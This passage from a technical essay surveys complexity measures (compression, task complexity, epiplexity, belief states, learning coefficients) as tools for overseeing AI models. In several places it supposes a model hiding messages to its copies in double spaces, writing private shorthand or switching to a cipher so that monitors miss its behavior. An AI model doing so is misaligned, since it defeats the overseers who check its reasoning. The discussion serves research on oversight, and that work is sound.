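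An overseer can check answers to these sums with only the line of code, but explaining the network requires dealing with its weights, most of whose bits have no bearing on any answer. Nobody knows how to find the shortest program for the function of a large language model, so researchers compress the weights or look for some other sign of a simple function. For instance, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, extended a method of counting how many different linear functions a network applies to different inputs. As their networks moved from memorising to generalising, this count fell along with the error on new examples.

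### Compressing networks that memorise and then generalise

Both studies examine grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples while doing badly on new ones, then suddenly gets the new ones right after much more training. If description length can distinguish a memorised table from a general rule, it should fall when this happens.

DeMoss and colleagues tested this on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using networks with one or two layers that saw 20% or 30% of the possible problems in training. When they ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the compressed size stayed nearly flat throughout, because random detail left over from initialisation and training dominated the file. They therefore removed detail before applying bzip2. They rounded the weights, replaced large tables of weights with products of smaller ones where that saved space, and searched for the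 smallest result that kept the loss within a set distance of the original. The compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those made from the raw weights.

Measured this way, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (pressure to keep their weights simple) never generalised, and their complexity generally stayed high. The rise and fall appeared at several settings of the permitted loss. With rounding alone, however, the estimates were about twice as large and did not show the pattern in some networks, so a developer using a slightly worse compressor could have missed the change.

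The main setting allowed the loss to change by up to 1. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that could lower the probability of a correct answer from nearly 100% to around 37%, so the compressed network may be noticeably worse than the original. The lowest complexities also came from networks that the researchers had trained to have low-rank tables, which their compression method exploits. The result is still good evidence that compression can show when a small network changes from memorising to generalising. It doesn't show which rule the network has learned, which an overseer would usually care about more.

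### How few bits can change behavior

A short addition to a large model can matter more than almost everything else in it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this precise with task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score on a task. Given a model with weights θ, the complexity of task T at score δ is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, ≥ δ }

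This is a form of conditional complexity that requires good enough performance instead of one exact string. It is uncomputable too, so the researchers looked for short programs and reported their lengths as upper bounds. The programs could give the model a compressed prompt, fine-tune it on a few compressed examples, or add a small set of extra weights. The tasks were school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and following instructions.

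Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That model's weights take up about 500 billion bits, so the program added less than a hundred-millionth to its size. For Olmo3-7B, a 3,992-bit program raised the translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale.

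The best scores could require much longer programs. The smallest model, SmolLM3, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included practice material for the same mathematics and instruction tests.

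These lengths exclude Python and its libraries, which the researchers treated as part of the machine. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library. The lengths do include a few lines of script, which make up much of the shortest programs. For the prompt-based methods, the script takes 3,704 bits, so a program of 4,358 bits would have only about 650 left for the prompt. Differences of a few hundred bits between models would mean very little.

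The broader finding doesn't depend on such small differences, and it is a problem for any measure of a model's total description length. Adding 4,358 bits to a model can raise its complexity by at most about that much, which is too little to detect by compressing a file of 500 billion bits. An overseer who has tested a model with one prompt may therefore know little about what it will do with another, even though the model has almost the same complexity with either prompt.

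Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why this matters for safety. If fine-tuning only brings out a skill the model already has, people with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching a new skill takes more information. They measure how much a model absorbs as the prequential code length minus the number of bits needed to encode the same number of new examples with the final model.

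Testing the final model on new examples makes a large difference. Suppose a model memorises 1,000 random yes-or-no labels. Sending them takes about 1,000 bits, since earlier labels don't help to predict later ones. The final model needs almost no bits to reproduce them, so the regret that Yang and colleagues use is about 1,000 bits. But new random labels still take at least a bit each, so excess description length is close to zero. Regret suits someone worried about what a model has memorised, and excess description length suits someone worried about what it has learned to do.

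For models whose weights are public, Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much access to the weights reduces the complexity of a dangerous task. This would require estimating the task's complexity without the model, which they consider difficult. Even without that estimate, finding a short program that unlocks a dangerous skill with access to the weights proves that the skill is easy to unlock. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the skill is hard to unlock, because there may be a prompt that nobody has found yet.

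### Description length on the six criteria

Kolmogorov complexity fails the first criterion, and its substitutes give only upper bounds, which can't show which of two models is more complex. Before training, a developer can calculate only the size of the weight file, which is the parameter count in other units. Prequential codes need a record of the training run, and evaluating a requential code takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training unless the developer has saved copies of the teacher.

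Even irrelevant re-encodings can change a model's description length. Putting the 1,000 units of a layer in a random order can add about 8,500 bits to the description of a network's weights, because specifying the order takes that many bits. That is nearly twice the length of the program that made Olmo3-32B good at school mathematics.

Some evidence on whether compressibility predicts detection comes from images, though it concerns the complexity of the data that a model imitates. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on each of 19 datasets, then trained six detectors to distinguish its images from real ones. They measured each dataset's complexity by its compressed size relative to its original size. Average accuracy was 76% to 82% on the four simplest datasets, 95% to 99% on the next five, and 80% to 91% on the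 eight most complex. Generators copied the simple images almost perfectly, and the variety of the complex images made the generators' mistakes harder to detect. The pattern also depended heavily on the detector, since the strongest one scored about 94% or more on every dataset. If oversight of language models behaves similarly, a higher complexity score could mean either easier or harder detection.

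The measure is also easy to game. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file size by three quarters but leaves the model about as hard to oversee. Setting a target for the number of bits in the chain of thought could make oversight harder, because a model could meet it by writing in a terse private shorthand. Short descriptions can be opaque in other ways, as with the cellular automaton Rule 110.

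Noise causes the opposite error, as it did with the billion coin tosses. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits, so a network with truly random weights would almost certainly score close to the maximum for its size. To avoid this, a measure must exclude noise from the count, which requires a way to decide which bits are noise.

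## Separating structure from randomness

A complexity measure can exclude noise by splitting an object's description into a part for its regularities and a part for its random detail, then counting only the first part. A billion coin tosses would score close to zero, and so would a billion ones, while a working program or a page of English would score higher. The difficulty is deciding where regularity ends, because that choice can change the score a great deal.

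### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel, a computer scientist, proposed a measure of this kind in 1988 under the name sophistication. It treats a string as a random pick from a set of strings. Describing the string then takes two steps: describing the set S, and saying which member to pick, which takes log₂|S| bits if the set has |S| members. The string is a typical member if no description of it, given the set, saves *c* bits or more. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version in which sophistication is the Kolmogorov complexity of the simplest set where the string *x* is typical:

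nsoph_c(*x*) = min { K(S) : K(*x* | S) > log₂|S| − *c* }

Suppose again that a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The set of all 1,000-toss sequences with exactly 700 heads has a very short description, and picking one sequence from it takes about 876 bits. If the tosses have no other pattern, the sequence is a typical member of the set, so its sophistication is tiny. A string of a billion ones also has tiny sophistication, because the set containing only that string has a short description.

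The allowance *c* determines what counts as a regularity. Picking the sequence from the set of all 1,000-toss sequences takes 1,000 bits, but a description that uses the bias takes about 886, a saving of 114. If *c* = 50, the saving exceeds the allowance, so the sequence is not typical of that set and the bias counts as a regularity. The sequence is typical if *c* = 150, and the bias then counts as noise.

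Effective complexity, which Gell-Mann and Lloyd proposed in 1996, replaces the set with a probability distribution. The length of the distribution's description measures the regularities, and its entropy measures the random detail. The choice of distribution depends on which regularities the observer considers important. For example, most people reading a model's chain of thought would treat stray double spaces as noise. If the model were using those spaces to pass a message to another copy of itself, an effective complexity that treated them as noise would leave the message out.

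Finzi and colleagues raise two further problems with sophistication. First, Chaitin's limit on proofs about Kolmogorov complexity also applies to sophistication, with a threshold that is often no more than a few thousand bits. Second, the definition sets no limit on how long programs can run. For example, two fluids form intricate patterns as they mix. These patterns add almost nothing to the score because a program with unlimited time could recompute them from simple laws and a suitable starting state, even though an overseer with a deadline could not.

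### Causal states in two small processes

Physicists who study time series instead measure how much information a predictor has to store. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities to every possible future, and each group of equivalent pasts is a causal state. In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced statistical complexity, C, which is the Shannon entropy of the causal states, or the average number of bits needed to record which state the process is in. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that no predictor can be as accurate as one that uses the causal states while storing less information.

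Excess entropy, E, is how much knowing a process's entire past reduces uncertainty about its entire future, measured in bits. It can't exceed C, since a predictor must store at least the information it uses. Both E and C are zero for a fair coin, which has only one causal state because past flips don't change the odds. They are also zero for an endless string of ones.

Two processes that produce 0s and 1s show how C and E can differ. The golden mean process never produces two 0s in a row. After a 1, a fair coin decides the next symbol, and after a 0, the next symbol is always 1. The even process produces 1s only in runs of even length. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, including zero, a fair coin decides the next symbol. If it is odd, the next symbol is always 1.

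Each process has two causal states, which we can call "free" (a coin decides) and "forced" (the next symbol must be 1). Both processes go from free to forced half the time and from forced to free every time. If *p* is the share of time spent in the free state, then *p* = ½*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3. The entropy rate, or average uncertainty per symbol, is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or 0.667 bits. The statistical complexity is

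C = 2/3 log₂(3/2) + 1/3 log₂ 3 = 0.390 + 0.528 = 0.918 bits

The excess entropy E is C minus the uncertainty about the present state that would remain after seeing the whole future. For the even process, no uncertainty would remain, because the process is in the free state now exactly when the number of 1s before the next 0 is even. E therefore equals C, which is 0.918 bits.

For the golden mean process, if the next symbol is 0, the process is currently in the free state. Two thirds of the time the next symbol is 1, which comes equally often from the free state and the forced state. After a 1, the process is in the free state either way, so later symbols can't be used to tell which state it came from. This leaves one bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time, an average of 0.6667 bits, so E is 0.9183 − 0.6667, or about 0.252 bits.

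| | Golden mean process | Even process |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No two 0s in a row | 1s only in even runs |
| Entropy rate | 0.667 bits | 0.667 bits |
| Statistical complexity | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Excess entropy | 0.252 bits | 0.918 bits |

*Information erasure lurking behind measures of complexity* (Wiesner, Gu and colleagues, 2009) proved that the gap between C and E equals the information that the predictor erases at each step. In the golden mean process, a 1 leads to the free state from either state, which erases the record of which state the process had been in. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) calls processes like this one, which hide much of their state from an observer, "cryptic". An overseer who began watching the even process partway through could work out its state at the moment they arrived as soon as a 0 appeared.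 With the golden mean process, they would recover only about a quarter of a bit about that state on average, however long they watched.

The even process is also harder because no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to identify its state. An observer who remembered only the last symbol would measure its entropy rate as 0.874 bits instead of 0.667. In *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, Crutchfield and Feldman (2001) make the general point that regularities an observer misses look like randomness. A monitor with a short context might therefore mistake a long-range pattern in a model's behavior for noise.

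Statistical complexity measures how much memory a process needs, which isn't the same as how hard the process is to explain. A sequence that repeats every 1,024 symbols has a statistical complexity of 10 bits, enough to record the position in the cycle. If the repeating block came from coin tosses, describing it would take about 1,024 bits. The measure also assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A good pseudorandom generator that cycled through 2¹²⁸ internal states would have a statistical complexity of 128 bits, but to any real observer its output would look like coin tosses, which have a statistical complexity of zero.

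### Belief states inside transformers

An observer who knows the rules of a process but not its current state can keep a probability for each state, and update these probabilities, called the belief state, after every symbol. For the even process, they start at 2/3 for the free state and 1/3 for the forced state. After a 1 they become 1/2 each, and after another 1 they return to 2/3 and 1/3. They keep alternating until the first 0, after which the observer always knows the state.

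In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these probabilities inside trained networks. They trained a small transformer to predict the output of Mess3, a process with three hidden states. Its belief states form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear regression on the network's activations (64 numbers at each position) recovered the same fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the method.

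For Mess3, the next-token probabilities carry the same information as the belief state, so a network that represented only its next-token prediction would give the same result. The researchers therefore tested a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The regression failed on the final layer alone but worked on all the layers together. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. This is good evidence that the network kept information about the future beyond the next token.

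Later work examined how networks organise this information. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the attention mechanism restricts how a transformer can update its belief states, which changes their geometry. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were merged into single tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10. When the processes were not fully separable, the networks still learned the separate version first and added dimensions later.

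This is encouraging because the work of explaining a network might grow with the sum of the parts instead of their product. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation for two agents that react to each other. Replacing the network's belief about one agent moved its predictions about 98% of the way to the expected result, although this did not work well for every process tested. The paper also found that recording the agents' behavior more coarsely can destroy the separation and force the network to use more dimensions. An overseer who keeps only summaries of what several AI agents did may therefore need a more complicated model of them than one who keeps full logs.

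Evidence from larger models is more mixed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes. Regressions recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, and inserting a different belief state changed the predictions accordingly. However, the researchers chose processes that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that the models might represent some other feature from which the belief states can be calculated.

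The results were weaker for text that resembles ordinary language. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had one model write text while a hidden variable with eight values nudged its word choices, then trained a small transformer on the result. The best R² was 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text that used the same eight nudges but switched between them in a different pattern, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the signal didn't depend on learning how the variable changes.

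In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief states without knowing in advance what the hidden states were. Five of 13 candidate groups of features passed the main predictive test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five, which seemed to track grammatical person, also had a positive score when Levinson intervened on it. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

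Nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary English, so nobody can calculate the statistical complexity of a large language model's training data. Belief states also describe what text is likely to come next, so finding them would help explain how a model predicts, but wouldn't by itself show whether the model is following its instructions.

### Thermodynamic depth

Lloyd and the physicist Heinz Pagels proposed thermodynamic depth in 1988 as a measure of how hard something is to put together. It is the entropy of the histories that could have led to the object's present state:

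D(*s*) = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability that state *s* came about through history *i*. Lloyd and Pagels wanted both random and perfectly ordered things to be shallow. They argued that a salt crystal is shallow and that the self-assembly of protein complexes is deep.

In *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, Crutchfield and Shalizi showed that the definition doesn't do this. As the histories get longer, the growth rate of the average depth approaches the entropy rate. The depth of a coin-toss sequence therefore grows by 1 bit per toss, even though the sequence is pure noise. Crutchfield and Shalizi argue that Lloyd and Pagels got the scores they wanted by choosing convenient states for each example.

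The depth can take almost any value, depending on how the observer divides the system into states. If everything counts as one state, the depth is zero. If the observer splits each state into *n* equally likely copies, the depth increases by log₂ *n* bits for every step of the history. For example, if an engineer added a random 128-bit identifier to every entry in an AI agent's log, the depth of the agent's history would rise by 128 bits per step, even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

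Crutchfield and Shalizi suggest using causal states and prove that these give the slowest growth consistent with accurate prediction. This makes the choice of states much less arbitrary, but the growth rate still measures randomness.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", for observers with limited computing power. The definition starts from minimum description length but allows only programs that finish within a time limit T. For a random dataset X, the best program is

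P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

where |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data, and E here means the average over possible datasets. The two parts of the minimum are the quantities of interest:

- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|, the structure that the observer can extract.
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks random to the observer.

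Pseudorandom numbers show what the time limit adds. Suppose a short program expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is only 128 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But an observer who can't break the generator would need about a million bits to encode the output and would learn nothing from it, so its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result for generators whose output no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses.

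They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some data sources epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. This is a weak guarantee, since the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40. The evidence that real data contain much more structure than this comes from measurements.

### Reading epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search all the programs that meet a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the regret of a prequential code, which is the network's loss on each training token just before training on it, minus the finished network's loss on the same token, summed over all tokens. On a plot of loss against training tokens, this is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

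For example, suppose a network with 100 million weights trains on a billion tokens. Its loss is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Part of training | Tokens | Average loss above the final loss | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 million | 0.55 nats | 55 million nats |
| Middle | 400 million | 0.10 nats | 40 million nats |
| Late | 500 million | 0.01 nats | 5 million nats |

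The total area is 100 million nats (144 million bits), or about 18 megabytes of structure. At 16 bits per weight, the network file would take up 200 megabytes, so on this estimate most of the file isn't structure learned from the data. If the final loss is 3 nats per token, encoding another billion tokens with the finished network would take 541 megabytes. The structure would then be about 3% of the two combined.

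A single loss curve isn't enough to find the epiplexity of a dataset, because epiplexity is defined by the best program that runs within the time limit. The researchers therefore vary the network's size and the amount of training, and choose the combination with the shortest total code. They count computing time as roughly 6 operations per weight for each training token and 2 per weight for each token they evaluate. The example would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations if the network evaluated a billion tokens. A different network might give a shorter total code with the same budget.

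The area is also only a heuristic, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the difference may be too high or too low. Requential coding gives a true code for the network with a known running time, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower. In the researchers' comparisons, the area was usually several times larger than the requential estimate, though the two tended to rank datasets similarly. The 18 megabytes could therefore turn out to be only a few megabytes.

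### What the epiplexity experiments found

Experiments on cellular automata separated structure from randomness most clearly. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under different rules from the same family as Rule 110. Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. Rule 30 had almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity, because the models made no progress in predicting it. Rule 54 had a good deal of both. Each rule takes eight bits to write down, so these differences could not be predicted from the length of the rule.

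The order of the data can also matter. When chess records listed the moves before the final position, a model could work out the position by following the moves. Putting the position first forced it to infer how the game had reached that point. With enough computing power, the position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. Models trained on it did about as well on chess puzzles as those trained on the usual moves-first order, and considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

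Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail such as exact pixel values. The researchers suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. But they don't think high epiplexity guarantees transfer to any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of what the structure is about.

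More computing power usually reveals more structure, but another experiment with Rule 54 found an exception. Models with a modest computing budget had to learn shortcuts, probably by recognising moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, a model that wrote out the intermediate steps did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. This model had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. A more powerful overseer may therefore need a shorter explanation than a weaker one.

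Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, applies the measure to markets and stresses that the result depends on the observer, the budget, the task and how the data are represented. He lists abuse of the choice of representation among the measure's failure modes. An AI developer could similarly influence the score by choosing the format of the logs.

### Using the overseer's budget as the bound

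The measures describe different things, and only epiplexity has a natural place for the overseer's computing budget.

| Measure | What it describes | Where the observer comes in | Could the overseer's computing budget be the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | One string | The allowance *c* | No, because a time limit makes it trivial for every string |
| Effective complexity | One object, through a distribution it belongs to | The choice of which regularities matter | Not as defined |
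| Statistical complexity and excess entropy | A source of data | What the observer records | Only indirectly, by limiting memory |
| Belief-state dimensions | A trained network | The hidden process that the researcher tests for | No |
| Thermodynamic depth | An object's history | The choice of states | No |
| Epiplexity | A dataset | The time limit and the kind of program | Yes |

Epiplexity describes data, but an overseer is concerned with a model. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a variant that measures how much an agent's internal state reveals about the hidden structure of its environment. This variant requires knowing that structure, and when it is unknown, the paper uses the original definition instead.

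A simpler approach is to treat the model's transcripts as the dataset and the monitor's computing budget as T. Epiplexity alone would then be misleading. If a model began writing in a strong cipher, its transcripts would look like noise to the monitor, so their epiplexity would fall even though the model had become much harder to oversee. Time-bounded entropy would rise, but it would also rise if the model chose its words more randomly. Comparing the entropy at the monitor's budget with the entropy at a much larger one could reveal some of the patterns that the monitor misses, but not a cipher too strong to break with the larger budget.

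Finzi and colleagues also define conditional versions of both quantities, for tasks such as labelling images. These fit oversight better, because most of what a monitor would have to predict in a transcript is irrelevant to whether the model misbehaved. Let X be a transcript and Y a label for whether the run included an unauthorised action. Then S_T(Y | X) is the length of the best program for judging transcripts within the budget, and H_T(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after using it.

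Suppose 5% of runs are bad. Before anyone reads a transcript, the uncertainty is 0.286 bits per run. If the best monitor within a small budget leaves 0.2 bits and the best within a large budget leaves 0.05, the transcripts contain most of the evidence, but extracting it takes a large budget. This measure is close to defining oversight difficulty as a failure rate at a stated budget. Estimating it requires labelled runs and a trained monitor, but anyone who has those can measure the monitor's failure rate directly. Conditional epiplexity would add the length of the judging program, which might distinguish two tasks on which monitors do equally well.

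Epiplexity has a mixed record on the other criteria. Developers can estimate it before a large training run, and Finzi and colleagues did so for a trillion tokens of text, images and video using published scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and data. But two models trained on the same data would get the same figure even if they later went through different reinforcement learning. Epiplexity also tends to grow with the amount of data and computing power, so researchers would have to show that it is more useful than model size. The experiments compared it with performance on new tasks, which is relevant to capability. None compared it with what a monitor catches.

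## Estimating how many parameters a network effectively uses

Epiplexity can't distinguish two models trained on the same data. A measure that can has to start from the trained weights. Counting the weights is too crude, because a network can usually compute the same function with many different settings of them. In the earlier example of a copied unit, if *u* and *v* are the weights from the two identical units to the output, only their sum affects the output. Raising *u* by 0.3 and lowering *v* by 0.3 leaves the output unchanged, so the two weights act as one effective parameter.

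The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models such as neural networks. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, is roughly half the number of parameters a model effectively uses.

### How quickly the volume of good weights shrinks

Suppose that no setting near the trained weights *w*\* has a lower loss than *w*\* itself. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. (For one weight this volume is a length, and for two weights it is an area.) As the tolerance ε gets very small, the volume shrinks according to

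V(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m* − 1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, *c* is a constant, and *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, which matters much less than λ.

In a regular model, every weight matters and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. With one weight and a loss of *w*², the settings within the tolerance run from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With *d* weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(*d*/2), so λ is half the parameter count. A loss of *w*⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and the range is −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

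A loss of *w*₁²*w*₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ ln 1/ε). The exponent of ε gives λ = 1/2, which is half the value for a regular model with two weights, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

| Loss | Weights | λ | Share of settings between −1 and 1 with a loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
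| *w*² | 1 | 1/2 | 1% |
| *w*⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 10% |
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 2 | 1 | 0.008% |
| (*w*₁ + *w*₂)² | 2 | 1/2 | 1% |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | 2 | 1/2 | 5.6% |

The fourth row is the case of the copied unit. Its two weights have the same coefficient as a single ordinary weight.

Steepness has no effect on λ. A loss of 100*w*² has the same λ as *w*², because the factor of 100 changes only *c*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that λ also stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how the weights are written down. λ can move in the opposite direction to the parameter count. In randomly generated deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one table of weights after another, they found that λ tended to fall as the number of layers rose.

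### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it toward those that fit the data. The free energy of a region around *w*\* is the negative logarithm of the region's total score, which combines how probable its weights were at the start with how well they fit *n* training examples. Regions with lower free energy get more of the probability. For large *n*, the free energy is

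F_n ≈ *n*L_n(*w*\*) + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*

plus a remainder that does not grow with *n*. The first term is the total loss on the training examples at *w*\*, where L_n is the average loss per example. The second term is a penalty for complexity, and the third is a small correction when the multiplicity is above 1.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 100 higher. After 10,000 examples, the lower loss reduces free energy by 100 units, but the higher learning coefficient adds 921, so the learner favors the simpler solution. The two solutions have equal free energy at about 117,000 examples, and after that the learner favors the more accurate one. Because the probability can shift abruptly from one solution to the other, some researchers expect neural networks to develop in stages.

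The penalty also appears in minimum description length. In the earlier example, stating the coin's bias took about ½ log₂ 1,000 bits, which matches the penalty because a coin model has one parameter and so λ = 1/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proved that for models like neural networks there is a two-part code in which λ log *n* is the main term in the length of the model's description.

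Developers train networks by adjusting a single setting of the weights step by step, and these proofs do not cover that process. Applying the formula to networks trained this way is an analogy that needs support from experiments.

### Estimating the coefficient from a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Lau and colleagues therefore defined a local learning coefficient (LLC), which considers only the region around one trained setting, and proposed a way to estimate it:

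1. Start a copy of the network at the trained weights *w*\*.
2. Move the weights slightly. Each move combines a step that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, a pull back toward *w*\*, and some random noise.
3. Record the loss on the batch and repeat, often thousands of times.
4. Discard the losses from before the curve levelled off, and average the rest.
5. Subtract the loss at *w*\* and multiply by *n*β.

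In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at *w*\*)

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the loss keeps the sampled weights near the trained ones. Its theoretically recommended value is 1/log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,400. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.002 above that of the trained weights, multiplying this difference by *n*β gives an estimate of about 145, which would mean the network is using roughly 290 parameters. Multiplying by *n*β works because noise in a direction where the loss rises quadratically adds about 1/(2*n*β) to the average loss, so each such direction contributes 1/2 to the estimate.

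The step size is the most important setting, and Lau and colleagues recommend tuning it separately for networks of different sizes. They describe several signs of trouble:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is still creeping up when sampling ends | Too few steps, or steps that are too small, so the estimate is too low | Sample for longer |
| The estimate explodes | Steps that are too large | Reduce the step size |
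| The estimate is negative | The sampler found weights with a lower loss than *w*\* | Reduce the step size or strengthen the pull |
| The estimate hardly reflects the shape of the loss | A pull that is too strong | Weaken the pull |

*From Global to Local* (2025), a comparison of sampling methods, warns that the standard sampler can produce inaccurate estimates that look plausible. A version that adjusts the step size for each weight was more stable, and when its steps were too large, it failed outright instead of returning plausible values.

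Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, pose a further problem because they may not be at a minimum of the loss. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) avoids the need for a baseline loss by using the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average. But measuring losses on random batches adds noise, which made up 77.5% of the total variance at one checkpoint of a small image classifier.

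Deep linear networks are the best test of the estimate's accuracy because theorists know their true LLCs. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates tracked the true values closely in networks with about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They also tested an ordinary image classifier, whose true LLC is unknown. Training choices that tend to favor simple solutions, such as a higher learning rate, gave lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This suggests that the estimate reflects a real property of the network but doesn't establish that its absolute value is right.

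### Tracking the coefficient through training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

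| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads (parts of an attention step) began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to continue patterns from earlier in the text |
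| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The last two changes together let the model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in the text. The LLC curve separated these changes without any information about attention heads, which is its main attraction for an overseer who doesn't know what to look for. Training runs from other random starting points had similar stages. But the researchers chose which changes to report after seeing the stages, and a model changes in so many ways during training that some matches could be coincidental.

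The direction of the change is harder to interpret. The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the model was building a new mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues found another fall in a second transformer, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Its LLC dropped between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same steps, its predictions improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so an overseer who took the falling LLC as good news would have missed the decline on large inputs.

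### Compressibility and billion-parameter models

Compression offers an independent check on larger models. If many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, rounding the weights coarsely should not raise the loss much. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They reduced the number of values each weight could take until the loss had risen by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLCs needed finer rounding, and linear fits to the relationship had an R² of at least 0.98.

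That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for the LLC. The fits left out some checkpoints, and both quantities generally rose during training, so almost any number that grew steadily would have correlated with the rounding. The LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic. They had to depart from the recommended temperature to get stable results, and they used different step sizes for different models. They therefore compared checkpoints of the same model rather than ranking models of different sizes. A single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end Nvidia chip.

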